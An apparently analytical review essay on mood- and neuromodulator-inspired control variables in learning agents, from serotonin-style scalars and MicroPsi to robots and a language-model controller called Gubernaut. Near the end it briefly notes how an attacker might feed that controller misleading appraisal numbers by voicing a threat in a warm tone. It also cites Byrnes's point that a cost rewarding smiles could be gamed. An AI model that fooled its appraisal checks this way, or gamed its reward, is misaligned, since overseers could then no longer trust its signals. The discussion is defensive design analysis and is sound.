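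An ablation in Pac-Mind tests the two serotonin scalars separately. With only the risk penalty switched on, collisions fell from 2.1% to 0.7%, and the average distance to a hazard rose from 3.1 to 5.2 cells. With only the entropy bonus, collisions were 2.5%, no better than the baseline. The caution therefore comes from the risk penalty, which rewards the agent for keeping away from ghosts. This is a sound but unsurprising engineering method, and calling both scalars "serotonin" obscures the difference between their effects.

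The scalars are also less independent than Fumarola and Ruan suggest. They found a strong three-way interaction in their regression and took it as support for "somewhat orthogonal control axes". But an interaction means each scalar's effect depends on the other two, which is, if anything, evidence against orthogonality.

### Could the trained agent change its mood?

The main claim of *Mood Manifolds* is that writing three numbers to memory is enough to change an agent from impulsive to cautious, with no change to its weights. The experiments in the table can't support this because they compare agents with different weights, each trained from scratch under its own setting. During evaluation, the agents always took the most probable action, so every difference in play between settings had to come from what the networks had learned.

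All three scalars appear in the learning update, but none appears in the actor's formula for choosing an action. If the agent trained at (4, 0, 0) were frozen and its scalars changed to (1, 0.05, 1), it would compute the same action probabilities from the same observations and act as before.

Fumarola and Ruan present a demonstration of switching, in which an impulsive agent's scalars change to the cautious setting after 100 steps of an evaluation episode. In their plot, entropy jumps and the agent moves away from the ghosts within tens of steps. Under their own equations, an agent with frozen weights could not do this. If the agent was still learning, tens of steps would allow only a few updates, since each update uses 20 steps of play. They also call the traces "illustrative" in the caption, and they write in their limitations section that they hold the scalars fixed within each episode.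 The plot is therefore not evidence that switching works.

Fumarola and Ruan state the problem most clearly in another manuscript with the same main title, subtitled *A Neuromodulatory Control Surface for Deep Reinforcement Learning* and apparently written later. They prove that a scalar used only in the training loss cannot alter a frozen policy, because the action probabilities depend on the observation and the weights, and changing the scalar affects neither. They also tested an agent with such scalars as a baseline. When they swept the scalars after training, the agent's results fell into one small cluster.

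The redesigned agent takes a vector m of three numbers (reward gain, hazard-cost gain and temperature) as input. The vector scales and shifts the network's internal activity h, roughly h → g(m) · h + b(m), with learned functions g and b. Each training episode uses a new random m, so the agent learns how to act across the whole range of values. One critic predicts reward and another predicts hazard cost, and m sets how much each prediction counts.

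Fumarola and Ruan report, from 12 seeds, that this version does switch. In an enlarged Pac-Mind, an agent with the same frozen weights had a collision rate of 5.8% on a reward-seeking setting and 0.9% on a cautious one. When the cost critic's alarm switched the agent to caution mid-episode, collisions after the alarm fell from 6.1% to 1.7%. In MiniHack, deaths after the alarm fell from 8.4% to 2.3%, and the agent lost 9.6% of its remaining reward. A very high hazard cost could make the agent freeze and stop collecting anything.

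When Fumarola and Ruan simply appended m to the observation, 3 of 12 training runs produced policies that behaved almost identically whatever the value of m. All of these numbers come from the designers, so independent replication would be useful.

In a third version, described in the slides for *Knobs of the Mind* (Fumarola and Ruan, 2025), one of three scalars can change how the agent acts while its network is frozen. This exploration scalar sets the softmax temperature, T = exp(k_ent), so moving it from −2 to 2 raises the temperature from about 0.14 to 7.4. The dopamine and risk scalars are used only to train the critics, which are also frozen when the agent runs. Yet the slides list all three as live controls and report that removing the risk scalar raised collisions from 2.5% to 11.7%. According to the formulas given, that increase would require critics trained without the risk penalty.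 Ruan, Fumarola and Torres showed this version at the ICML machine learning conference as an Amazon expo demonstration, a company presentation rather than a peer-reviewed paper.

### Would the optimiser cancel the dopamine gain?

Even during training, a constant k_DA may not do much. In the plain update rule, when k_ent is 0, multiplying δ by 4 is the same as multiplying the learning rate by 4. The "dopamine" scalar therefore controls the learning rate, a role Doya gave to acetylcholine. It also shouldn't change the critic's final predictions, because learning settles where the average error is zero, and scaling the error doesn't move that point. Fumarola and Ruan report that a high gain enlarged the critic's values, both positive and negative. A fully trained critic shouldn't show this, but one that was further along in training than the baseline might.

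There is a further complication, because they trained with Adam, a widely used optimiser that rescales each update. For every weight, Adam takes a step of

α · m / (√v + ε)

where m is now a running average of recent gradients (the raw directions of change), v is a running average of their squares and ε is a tiny constant. Multiply every gradient by 4 and m grows fourfold, v grows sixteenfold and √v grows fourfold, so the step stays the same. A constant gain on the error cancels almost exactly.

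The cancellation is incomplete for two reasons. The first is that k_DA doesn't multiply the entropy bonus. Under Adam, the mixed setting with k_DA = 4 and k_ent = 0.05 behaves like k_DA = 1 with k_ent = 0.0125, so raising k_DA in effect weakens the bonus. The entropies in the MiniHack table fit this, since the mixed setting has 0.66 and high serotonin alone has 0.88.

The other is gradient clipping. Fumarola and Ruan shrank any gradient longer than 1 to length 1, a step that normally comes before Adam. Without the gain, two gradients of length 0.2 and 2 enter Adam as 0.2 and 1. With a gain of 4, they enter as 0.8 and 1, so small errors count for nearly as much as large ones. The gain does change learning here, but not in the way "heightened reward sensitivity" suggests.

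Clipping alone might have tripled the death rate in MiniHack, but that seems like a large effect for it to have. The entropy bonus can't explain the difference between the high-dopamine and baseline agents, because both had k_ent = 0. The code may also differ from the written description. A control with k_DA = 1 and four times the learning rate would help identify the cause, as would a run without clipping, but the manuscript reports neither.

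The cancellation applies only to a constant gain. If k_DA jumps from 1 to 4 during training and the gradients are otherwise similar, the average v takes time to catch up. With Fumarola and Ruan's settings, Adam's steps would be about 2.6 times their old size after 100 more updates and 1.2 times after 1,000. A gain that rises briefly after a surprise could therefore speed up learning for a while.

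### Numbers that follow the agent's experience

Fumarola and Ruan chose their scalars by hand. In Doya's account, something in the brain adjusts such scalars, and two later designs include a mechanism meant to do the same.

Lee, Liebana and colleagues (2024), in *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation*, combine Doya's mapping with the two kinds of uncertainty that Yu and Dayan attributed to acetylcholine and noradrenaline. They left serotonin out, judging that the evidence does not converge on one interpretation. Their agent measures A, the spread in an action's payoffs that would remain however much it learned, and E, its own ignorance about the average payoff. To estimate E it keeps several learners running side by side and checks how much they disagree. It then sets

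α = E / (E + A)

β = 1 / (average E over the actions)

Suppose A is 1. When the learners mostly agree and E is 0.1 for every action, the learning rate is 0.09 and β is 10, so the agent learns slowly and usually chooses the action it values most. If the payoffs change and E rises to 4, the learning rate becomes 0.8 and β drops to 0.25, so the agent explores widely and learns quickly from each new payoff. A larger A lowers the learning rate, so the agent revises its estimates less when an action's payoffs are naturally noisy than when they have changed.

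Lee and colleagues tested this on a bandit task, in which the agent repeatedly chooses one of five options with random payoffs. After every 500 choices, there was a 40% chance that all the payoffs would change. Over 210 random seeds, their agent lost less reward in total than either an ordinary softmax agent or a standard method that favours uncertain options. It did worse than both just after a change, while it was exploring, but better later. Versions given the true uncertainties did better still, which suggests that the formulas are sensible but limited by the agent's uncertainty estimates.

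A bandit is about the simplest task that could show the effect, since no choice affects the next situation. Lee and colleagues only sketch a version for deep networks. The agent also learns throughout. In a frozen agent, the β rule could still change behaviour if something kept measuring E, but the α rule would have no effect.

*Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (Tiwari, 2025) names its variables after feelings instead of chemicals. Stress is a running average of the magnitudes of negative TD errors. Curiosity is a running average of a small side network's error in predicting the next observation. Confidence is 1 / (1 + variance of recent value predictions). Stress multiplies the learning rate by up to six, low curiosity raises the entropy bonus, and high confidence makes each policy update smaller.

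Stress changes the learning rate, which Adam applies after its rescaling, so Adam would not cancel the effect. The confidence formula looks less sound. An agent that never finds a reward in a maze would predict a value near zero everywhere. The variance would then also be near zero, so confidence would be close to its maximum even though the agent has learned nothing.

EILS is best treated as a proposal with a pilot experiment. Tiwari ran five seeds in each environment. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the simulator roughly tripled gravity and doubled the pole's mass after 500 episodes. The EILS agent recovered in 45 episodes and had a success rate of 76.5%, compared with 18.6% for standard PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a common training method). In a maze with a single reward, the success rates were 88.7% for EILS and 12.4% for PPO.

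The CartPole comparison is badly unbalanced, though. By the time gravity changed, the PPO agent's learning rate had decayed to 0.00001, too low for it to adapt, while stress raised the EILS agent's to about 0.0018, 180 times higher. The main comparison lacks the natural control, which is PPO with a constant learning rate of 0.0003, the base rate in EILS. So the experiment shows that an agent needs a usable learning rate when the world changes, but not whether it needs anything like stress.

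### Learning the modulation itself

In all of these designs, a person decides what each number means. Several groups have instead let training find a useful modulatory signal.

Thomas Miconi and colleagues developed differentiable plasticity, in which each connection has a fixed part and a part that keeps changing while the network runs. The strength of the connection from neuron i to neuron j is

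w_ij + a_ij · H_ij(t)

where H is a trace that grows when the two neurons are active together. Ordinary training sets w and a over many episodes, while H starts from zero in each one. In a later version, called backpropamine, the network also produces a signal M(t) that multiplies every change to H, so it can learn when to learn. Miconi and colleagues found that this helped on some small reinforcement learning tasks, and that it slightly improved a language model of a few million parameters. M is a variable that acts on learning, but here learning continues after the main training has ended, so M can still affect later behaviour.

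Other networks modulate the activity of neurons rather than their learning. Eseoghene Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues added neuromodulatory units to policy networks that had to adapt to a family of related tasks. The network learns during training how these units should scale the activity of ordinary neurons in each task context. *Walking the Weight Manifold* (2025) applies the idea to the weights. Training normally searches for one good set of weights, a single point in the space of possible settings. This method trains a smooth surface of such points, and the context variables determine which point the network uses.

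A recurrent network may not need a separate modulator. OIST describes a 2018 experiment in which Jane Wang and colleagues trained such a network on many bandit tasks with different reward probabilities. Afterwards it adapted to new probabilities with its weights fixed, because its internal activity tracked how much reward each option was giving. In *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence*, Wang (2020) classes Doya's scheme as tuning the learning algorithm's own parameters, which she describes as one of the most straightforward kinds of meta-learning. The recurrent network goes further because training gives it an entire fast learning procedure.

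Some of that internal activity may act as a learning rate or a temperature, but it isn't labelled. To find out how "uncertain" such an agent is, a researcher has to search its activity for a pattern that tracks uncertainty, then change that pattern to see whether the agent's behaviour changes too. In the agent built by Lee and colleagues, E is a number in the program, so a researcher can print it directly.

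## What did earlier cognitive architectures and robots build?

Most reinforcement learning agents pursue one reward, and adding a few global numbers changes how they learn or explore. An agent with several needs must also decide when to drop one activity for another. In the 1960s, Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence, concluded that such an agent needs a way to interrupt itself, and that much of what people call emotion is this mechanism at work.

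### Interrupting a serial processor

Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, assumed that a mind attends to only a few things at a time. Its program is therefore a hierarchy of routines, in which "walk to the 1400 block" calls "walk the length of a block", which calls single steps. Every routine needs a rule for handing control back, and Simon lists four. A routine can end when it reaches its goal, when the result is good enough, when its time runs out (impatience), or when it has tried a certain set of methods without success (discouragement). The coding agent that repeats a failed call needs something like the last two rules. Refusing a call that has failed three times is a crude form of discouragement.

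Several needs can share one processor by waiting in a queue, provided that satisfying them takes only a small part of the available time. Each need must also join the queue early enough. Hunger, for example, must begin while there is still time to find food before the body's stores run out.

A queue fails when something can't wait, so Simon added an interrupt system. It needs a process that monitors for urgent conditions almost continuously and can set aside whatever program is running. He describes three sources of interruption: sudden events such as a loud noise, bodily needs, and alarming associations from memory. The drive behind a bodily need grows with the hours of deprivation and interrupts the program once it crosses a threshold. The drive usually grows faster when the body keeps a smaller reserve of what it needs.

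On this account, the interruption causes the racing heart and the feeling. Simon cites evidence that animals still display normal emotional behaviour after extensive damage to the nerves linking the brain with the system that controls heart rate and similar functions. He argues that emotion fades with practice because practice reduces interruptions. A beginner on a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to look at the road, while a skilled rider has one program that covers both talking and balancing. Simon also notes that if an alarming stimulus persists, it may keep interrupting the response it set off, so nothing organised gets done.

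Simon didn't build the full system. His closest example was EPAM, a program that modelled rote learning and could stop studying one syllable when the next appeared. His theory also makes no definite prediction about whether social life becomes more or less emotional with experience, because people learn new triggers while they learn to prevent old ones. I think a more basic gap is that the theory doesn't account for moods. Someone can be gloomy all afternoon without abandoning any task, and modelling that requires a slowly changing variable rather than an interrupt.

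### Allen's three layers

According to Gat's *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998), most roboticists in the mid-1980s divided a robot's control system into three parts. A sensing system built a model of the world, a planner decided what to do, and an execution system carried out the plan. If someone stepped in front of such a robot, it had to update its model and make a new plan before it could stop.

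In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) divided a robot's control system by behaviour. Each layer connects sensors to motors and works without the layers above it. He called this a subsumption architecture because higher layers take over, or subsume, the role of lower ones. The robot, called Allen in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990), had a ring of twelve sonars, and a separate computer ran most of its program.

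Allen's lowest layer kept the robot from touching anything. It treated each sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, with a strength that fell with the square of the distance. If the combined force was large enough, the robot turned and moved in the direction of that force. A separate reflex halted forward motion whenever something was directly ahead.

The second layer made Allen wander. About every ten seconds it generated a random heading, then added the repulsive forces that the lowest layer had already computed, which bent the heading around obstacles. It sent the resulting command down a wire to the input of the lowest layer's turning module, where it replaced the usual command to flee. Brooks calls this replacement "suppression". His other mechanism, "inhibition", blocks a module's output without replacing it. The halt reflex had its own wire, which the second layer did not touch,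 so wandering could change Allen's direction but could not switch off the reflex.

The third layer looked for a distant open place and sent a heading towards it, which suppressed the random headings. The layers below could still push the robot off course, so the third layer measured how far the wheels had taken it and sent corrections.

Brooks later made suppression safer by shortening how long each message lasts. In the 1986 version, one message could hold a wire for a long preset period. In the later version, a message holds it for two clock ticks, or about 0.08 seconds on most of his robots, so the higher layer has to keep sending messages to stay in control. If that layer crashes, the lower one regains control almost at once.

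The evidence is a demonstration, with no comparison against another controller. Allen spent a few hours in a laboratory and a machine room without hitting anything, although Brooks notes that the people around it took care to move slowly. Two people could herd it through a doorway. Because of sonar errors, it sometimes chose a goal on the far side of a wall, then stopped where the pull of the goal and the push of the wall cancelled out. The stuck layers could not detect this problem, but a module that monitored for idleness detected it after a few seconds and picked a new goal.

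Brooks planned eight levels of competence, ending with reasoning about how objects behave. By 1986 he had finished two and part of the third, using a sonar routine in place of the planned stereo vision. The approach needs little hardware. In two later toy cars, Tom and Jerry, all three layers fitted on one chip with 256 logic gates. One layer attracted the car to moving objects, and the collision reflex stopped it from touching them. Together they made the car follow things at a short distance, although neither layer contained a rule for following.

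*Is there a Future for AI without Representation?* (Müller, 2007) argues that Brooks kept representations in this work but gave up a central controller that uses them to decide what the whole robot does. Allen computes with sonar readings, and Toto, a later robot, built a map. Brooks presented the work as an attack on the idea that intelligence needs an internal model of the world, which Müller considers the wrong emphasis.

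Unlike most state layers, subsumption had nowhere to keep a single number, such as strain, that every part of the robot could read, because Allen's modules shared no memory. The layers are also less separate than the diagrams suggest. The wander layer reads one of the lowest layer's internal signals and writes to one of that layer's internal inputs, so an engineer who redesigns the lowest layer may have to redesign everything above it.

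In *Layered Control Architectures in Robots and Vertebrates*, Prescott, Redgrave and Gurney use evidence from neuroscience and animal behaviour to argue that this layered arrangement partly resembles the brain. For example, the startle reflex survives damage to the amygdala, much as the robot Allen's collision reflex would survive the loss of its upper layers.

### Sloman's layers and the cost of attention

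The philosopher Aaron Sloman also divided the mind into layers, but by the kind of processing they do. Reactive processes respond directly to what is happening. Deliberative processes let the agent consider actions it has not taken and compare their likely results. Self-monitoring, which Sloman calls meta-management, lets the agent observe and redirect its own deliberation, for example when it notices that it has spent an hour on a hopeless plan.

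*A proposal for a study of motive processing* (Beaudoin and Sloman, 1991) builds on Simon's theory. Beaudoin and Sloman stress that people have many independent motives that don't derive from any one top-level goal. Deliberation is too slow to take up every new motive, so they proposed a filter. Each motive gets a quick, rough score for importance and urgency, called its insistence, and only a motive whose insistence exceeds the filter's current threshold can interrupt deliberation. Their group's test case was a simulated nursery in which a robot nursemaid must recharge babies and keep them out of ditches. While the robot is pulling one baby out of a ditch, the threshold should be high enough that another baby's half-empty battery doesn't distract it.

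The filter has to use little computation, so it will make mistakes. Estimating a motive's importance accurately would require the deliberation that the filter is meant to protect.

Unlike Simon, Sloman concludes that emotion is a by-product of a system with limited attention, and that intelligence doesn't require it. He traces states such as grief to motives that keep getting through the attention filter when the person is trying to think about something else. Similarly, a computer running too many programs can spend most of its time switching between them, even though nobody built in a component to make it do so. Sloman therefore rejects the neurologist Antonio Damasio's argument, based partly on patients with brain damage, that good decisions depend on emotion.

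In the 1990s Ian Wright built part of the scheme as a simulated nursemaid called MINDER1. It showed that the filter and the interruptions could run as a program, but not that an agent with all three layers outperforms a simpler one. The full architecture remained a framework for comparing possible minds, and designers who use it can decide where reaction ends and deliberation begins.

### Psi and MicroPsi: needs that change how an agent thinks

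The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner's Psi theory includes the slow variables that Simon's interrupts lack. An agent's needs determine its goals, and a few global modulators determine how it perceives, remembers and plans while pursuing them. *PSI* (2013) describes five basic human needs. Because these include certainty and competence as well as bodily needs, an agent can be driven to explore or practise even when it is well fed.

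Joscha Bach developed the theory into a software architecture called MicroPsi. A need there works like a tank that empties over time and that suitable events refill. In a later version of the model, the tank's level v runs from 0 to 1 and the target is a full tank. Two signals tell the rest of the agent about it:

urge = w(1 − v)²

urgency = w((k − t)/k)²

Here w is the need's weight, t is the time left to satisfy it, and k is how far ahead a deadline starts to matter. For a water tank with w = 1 and k = 60 minutes, the urge is 0.01 when the tank is 90% full, 0.25 when it is half full and 0.64 at 20%. Urgency is 0.04 with 48 minutes left and 0.64 with 12. Squaring lets the agent ignore small deficits. Because urge and urgency are separate signals, a mild need with a close deadline can still get the agent's attention.

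Modulators then respond to these signals. Bach (2015), in lecture slides on MicroPsi, shows four of them:

| Modulator | What moves it | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Arousal | Rises with the strength and urgency of all needs together | Readiness to act, and the speed and energy of responses |
| Resolution level | Rises with the strength of the current goal's urge, falls with its urgency | Detail in perception, recall and planning |
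| Selection threshold | Rises with the strength and urgency of the current goal, falls when the agent feels less competent | How far a rival motive must lead before it takes over |
| Securing rate | Falls when the leading motive is strong or urgent, rises with uncertainty and low competence | How often the agent checks its surroundings |

If water is the agent's only need, the target for arousal is urge + urgency − 1, on a scale from −1 to 1. The target is −0.71 when the tank is half full with 48 minutes left, and 0.28 when the tank is 20% full with 12 minutes left. Arousal moves towards this target at a set speed, much as strain does in the coding agent. When there are many needs, MicroPsi combines them so that their total effect approaches a ceiling.

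The resolution level affects thinking most directly. MicroPsi stores knowledge as a network, and activity spreads from the current need to whatever the agent has learned to associate with it. A high resolution level lets activity spread widely, so the agent considers more details and usually plans more accurately. At a low level, the agent decides faster but makes more mistakes. For example, if it compares only two or three features, it might mistake any round bush for a hazel and walk over to it for nothing, but it will start moving before its fuel runs out.

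The selection threshold prevents dithering. Suppose an agent is at a well, its hunger and thirst are both about 0.5, and the nearest food is far away. Without a threshold, the agent would leave after a few sips, when hunger became the stronger motive, and turn back when thirst overtook hunger on the way. If a rival motive has to lead by 0.2, the agent keeps drinking until its thirst falls to 0.3. This is hysteresis again, but here the required lead can change with the situation.

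Dörner and Starker, in *Should successful agents have Emotions?*, describe a sudden loss of competence that raises an agent's arousal and lowers its resolution level. The agent then plans roughly, recalls fewer options and acts quickly and riskily. An observer could call this anger, although neither Psi nor MicroPsi contains a variable with that name. Bach (2012), in *A Framework for Emergent Emotions, Based on Motivation and Cognitive Modulators*, contrasts this approach with appraisal models, which classify events to assign an emotion but explain little about how the emotion works inside the agent's thinking.

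Dörner and Starker also ran an ablation. Their agents controlled a steam-powered robot on a simulated island, where they had to find water and fuel, avoid damage and collect nuggets. They compared 20 agents, each with different emotional parameters, with the same 20 agents with arousal and the resolution level fixed at a medium value. The agents whose modulators could vary broke down far less often (t = −7.96) and collected far more nuggets (t = 14.62). They also visited fewer places and made fewer failed attempts to use objects.

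Those differences are enormous for groups of 20, so the comparison may not have been fair. The degrees of freedom reported for the nugget test imply that counts in one group varied more than ten times as much as in the other. That would happen if the agents with fixed modulators found almost no nuggets, in which case a medium setting may just have been a bad one. Dörner and Starker tried no other constants, and because they fixed both modulators together, the result can't show which one mattered. A comparison with the best constant values would have been a much harder test. The experiment shows that the modulators affected behaviour in this program, but it is less certain that varying them was an advantage.

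They also compared Psi agents with 20 people who played the same game for two hours, and reported a canonical correlation of 0.88 across eight measures, such as breakdowns and nuggets found. Canonical correlation weights the measures to make the match as close as possible, which overstates the match when the sample is small. The result is therefore weak evidence that people and Psi agents work the same way.

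### Robots with drives and hormones

Kismet, which Cynthia Breazeal built at MIT in the late 1990s, was a robotic head with large eyes, movable ears and expressive lips. According to *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017), it grew out of Cathexis, an architecture that gave a pet robot called Yuppy six basic emotions. Kismet had three drives, for social contact, stimulation and rest, each with a comfortable middle range. Too little social contact made it look for faces, and too much made it turn away. Its expression depended on three further numbers for arousal, valence and stance (how open it was to approach).

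Breazeal and Brian Scassellati recorded these variables while a person played with the robot. When the person waved a toy too vigorously, the stimulation drive left its range and Kismet showed distress. When the person eased off, the drive and the expression recovered. Other tests examined whether people could identify Kismet's expressions and whether the robot could recognise praise or scolding from tone of voice. The recordings demonstrate regulation, but it depended on a cooperative person who read Kismet's face and changed the play, so they do not show that drives would help a robot that works alone.

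Lola Cañamero's 1997 paper mainly presents a design for creatures in a grid world that have body variables such as blood sugar and heart rate. Their emotions release simulated hormones that change these variables and how the creatures perceive them, which in turn changes which need drives their behavior.

In her later work with Orlando Avila-García, two robots competed for two resources, and each had to keep two body variables within limits to stay "alive". The researchers measured how long a robot survived, how close its variables stayed to their ideal values and how evenly it satisfied both needs. This line of work includes a paper on hormonal modulation of perception in the symposium proceedings *Agents that Want and Like* (2005). The hormone changed how strongly a robot responded to signals from its body and surroundings, rather than selecting an action, so an existing controller could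 cope with a competitor it was not designed for. Avila-García and Cañamero reported that this helped, and that the robots began to behave as if fleeing or pushing a rival aside. With only two resources and a handful of variables, though, a designer could probably have achieved the same with a rule for avoiding the competitor.

Jeffrey Krichmar took the chemicals' names more literally. In a 2013 study, he placed a wheeled robot with a small neural network in an open arena, modelled on a test in which anxious rodents stay near the walls and bolder ones explore the middle. A stressful event such as a bright light activated simulated serotonin cells, which favoured following the walls or going home. Novel objects activated dopamine cells, which favoured exploring. Simulated acetylcholine and noradrenaline helped the network filter out irrelevant events.

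Krichmar recorded which behaviour the robot chose before and after each event, with and without signals from simulated frontal areas that held the two systems in check. Without the check on serotonin, the robot stayed withdrawn for longer after a stressful event. The design can switch a real robot between caution and curiosity. But Krichmar built in the link between serotonin and withdrawal, so the robot's behaviour can't test whether serotonin causes withdrawal in animals. He compared the robot with rodents only qualitatively.

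### How learning agents used emotion

Moerland and colleagues found 52 papers that combined emotion with reinforcement learning. They sorted the papers by what triggers the emotion, what form it takes and what it does. One common trigger is homeostasis, in which the signal depends on a body variable such as energy. Another is appraisal, which they link to intrinsic motivation. An appraisal such as novelty depends on the agent's history and its model of the world, so it can arise anywhere, unlike a food reward, which requires food to be present.

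Homeostasis is easy to turn into a reward. In one simple form, the agent's drive is the square of its deficit, and its reward is the amount by which the drive falls. If the target water level is 1.0, drinking enough to go from 0.2 to 0.6 gives a reward of 0.64 − 0.16 = 0.48. Drinking the same amount again, from 0.6 to 1.0, gives only 0.16. Drinking becomes less rewarding as the water level rises, so the agent turns to its other needs without being told to.

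Designs differed in how they used the emotion variable. Some added it to the reward or included it in the observation that the policy reads. Others used it to set the learning rate or the amount of exploration, as in Doya's mapping, or to bias the choice of action. In some, it was only a display for people. Because all of these are called "emotion", it is easy to credit one design with results from another. For example, if showing emotion on a robot's face makes users more patient, that isn't evidence that the same variable speeds up learning.

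Moerland and colleagues note that anger and disgust are hard to separate in models with only a few dimensions, such as valence and arousal. Both emotions are unpleasant and can be intense, but anger calls for confronting something and disgust for avoiding it. If a state layer passes on only valence and arousal, the policy has to select between these responses using other information.

### Fixed machinery over learned components

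Two proposals from 2022 bring the older idea of built-in needs to systems that learn almost everything else. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, published *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a position paper that describes a complete agent without reporting a test of one. The agent learns a world model that predicts what its actions will lead to. It plans by imagining sequences of actions and choosing the one with the lowest total cost:

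C(s) = Σ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼ TCⱼ(s)

The designer fixes the intrinsic costs IC, which play the role of pain or hunger. The trainable costs TC predict future intrinsic costs. The configurator module sets the weights u and v for the current task and adjusts the perception, world-model and acting modules.

Suppose a robot can take a short route with a damage cost of 0.3 and an energy cost of 0.2, or a long route with costs of 0.1 and 0.5. If both weights are 1, the totals are 0.5 and 0.6, so the robot takes the short route. If the configurator triples the weight on damage, the totals become 1.1 and 0.8, and the robot takes the long route. The change takes effect immediately because the robot recomputes the costs whenever it plans. A policy whose risk penalty was trained into frozen parameters can't adjust this way.

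LeCun leaves open how the configurator would learn to break a task into subgoals, which is much of a top-level controller's job. The hard-wired cost terms take their input from a learned perception module, so what they respond to can change even though their formulas don't. And if the configurator can set a term's weight close to zero, hard-wiring that term does little to guarantee that it affects behaviour. Later work from LeCun's group at Meta used learned world models to plan a robot arm's movements towards a goal image, but this tested only the world model, not the configurator or the built-in drives.

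In a 2023 critique of LeCun's proposal, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argued that nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that makes an agent care about people. A cost that responds to smiles, for instance, could reward the agent for producing smiles by any means. The trainable costs only learn to predict the intrinsic ones, so they would have the same fault.

In his 2022 series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex and begins life knowing almost nothing useful. He estimates that it makes up about 96% of the human brain's volume. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and its circuits come largely from the genome. It has its own simple senses, triggers reflexes and supplies the signals that train the learning subsystem.

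Byrnes proposes learned predictors, which he calls thought assessors, to explain how a circuit built before birth can respond to an idea that a person learns at thirty, such as a tax audit. Each assessor learns to forecast one steering signal, such as a flinch or a release of stress hormones. When the person thinks about the audit, the assessors predict that stress is likely, and the steering subsystem can react to that prediction without representing taxes. In AI agent terms, the assessors are appraisers trained by the fixed layer that reads them.

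Byrnes's account is more specific than LeCun's about how fixed and learned parts communicate, but both are hypotheses, not working machines. Many neuroscientists would say the cortex has more structure at birth than Byrnes allows. The division between fixed and learned parts also isn't strict, since some learning takes place in the brainstem. Byrnes acknowledges that he doesn't know the circuits behind human social instincts such as compassion, which are the circuits he would most like engineers to be able to copy.

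## What happens when a controller with its own state is wrapped around a language model?

Gubernaut, the controller that Sharma described in July 2026, gives a language model much the same division that Byrnes proposes for the brain. A learned component reduces each message to a few numbers, and a fixed component reacts to the numbers without reading the message. Gubernaut is meant to keep an agent calm when a user insults it, flatters it or draws it into a repetitive exchange, without retraining the model. Sharma founded the company that develops Gubernaut and so has a stake in the results, but the published record includes transcripts, judges' scores and five logged failures, which readers can use to examine what the controller itself contributed.

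### From a message to a posture

On every turn, a small language model called the appraiser (Claude Haiku 4.5 in the experiments) first rates the user's message for intensity I, from 0 to 1, and valence v, from −1 for hostile to +1 for friendly. Ordinary code measures how repetitive the recent messages have been. The controller receives only these three numbers. It updates its state and picks a posture, made up of a written instruction and a limit on the temperature. The host model, the large language model that the agent runs on, then reads the raw message, the posture's instruction, some remembered episodes, and a document that sets out the agent's identity and values, and writes the reply.

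The controller's state has three parts, called equilibrium, arousal and perseveration (being stuck). Arousal a does most of the work, and it follows two equations:

P = I · max(0, −v)

a ← clip(a + gP − d)

P is the provocation drive, which is above zero only when the message is hostile. The gain g sets how strongly provocation raises arousal, d is how much arousal falls each turn, and clip keeps the result between 0 and 1. Sharma withholds the real values of g and d, so the table uses invented ones, g = 0.5 and d = 0.1. The last column shows what would happen if the drive depended on intensity but not valence.

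| Turn | Message | I | v | P | Arousal | Arousal if P = I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hostile | 0.8 | −0.9 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| 2 | Hostile | 0.8 | −0.9 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 3 | Hostile | 0.8 | −0.9 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 4 | Apology | 0.7 | +0.6 | 0 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

A heartfelt apology is an intense message, so a controller that ignores valence treats it as more pressure and arousal hits the ceiling.

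Arousal falls by the same amount each turn however high it is, so it rises only when the drive exceeds d/g, which is 0.2 with the invented constants. A mildly sarcastic message with I = 0.4 and v = −0.4 has a drive of 0.16, so fifty such messages in a row would leave arousal at zero. A drive that stays above 0.2 eventually pushes arousal to its ceiling. The coding agent's strain variable, by contrast, hovers around the failure rate under a steady mix of failures and successes.

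The posture is normally "default", which instructs the host model to reply calmly and base its replies on evidence. High arousal switches it to "inhibit", which sets a low temperature and instructs the model to answer the evidence and not mirror the hostility. A single message that is hostile and intense enough also triggers "inhibit" immediately, because arousal would take several turns to build up. If recent messages are too repetitive, the "reground" posture instructs the model to drop its current approach and find a new one. The code measures repetition only in the messages the agent receives, so an agent that gave the same answer to five differently worded questions would not trigger "reground".

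A recovery window of a few turns also follows each "inhibit" episode, during which the host model gets an explicit message that the tension is over.

The controller has no text input, so nobody can attack it by hiding instructions in a message (prompt injection). Sharma claims this immunity only for the controller and had not yet tested it with real attacks. The appraiser and the host model both read the raw text, and an attacker may still be able to feed the controller the wrong numbers, for instance by making a threat in a warm tone. Sharma acknowledges that valence measures tone, not intent.

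### Three repairs to the recovery mechanism

The first version of Gubernaut made the mistake in the table's last column. In a scripted conversation, a user attacked the agent for four turns and then apologised, and its arousal rose during the apologies. Sharma logged this as a failure, added valence to the drive, and repeated the test with newly worded apologies not used in development. Arousal then fell on every apology turn.

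After the repair, arousal came down but the replies didn't recover, probably because the transcript is a second memory that the controller does not reset, and the host model could still read the whole quarrel there. Sharma added the recovery window to tell the model that the episode had ended. The window then opened while attacks were continuing, so the final version opens it only when the current message has a non-negative valence.

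The second of the three failures is the most instructive for designers of stateful controllers. A variable can return to its target while the behaviour it represents does not, and a log of the variable would not show the problem.

### Calmer replies, mostly from the more excitable models

Sharma tested Gubernaut on four host models: Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. Each model wrote replies with and without the controller. All four models then scored every reply for reactivity, from 1 (calm and directed at the evidence) to 5 (highly reactive), which gave 16 pairings of writer and judge.

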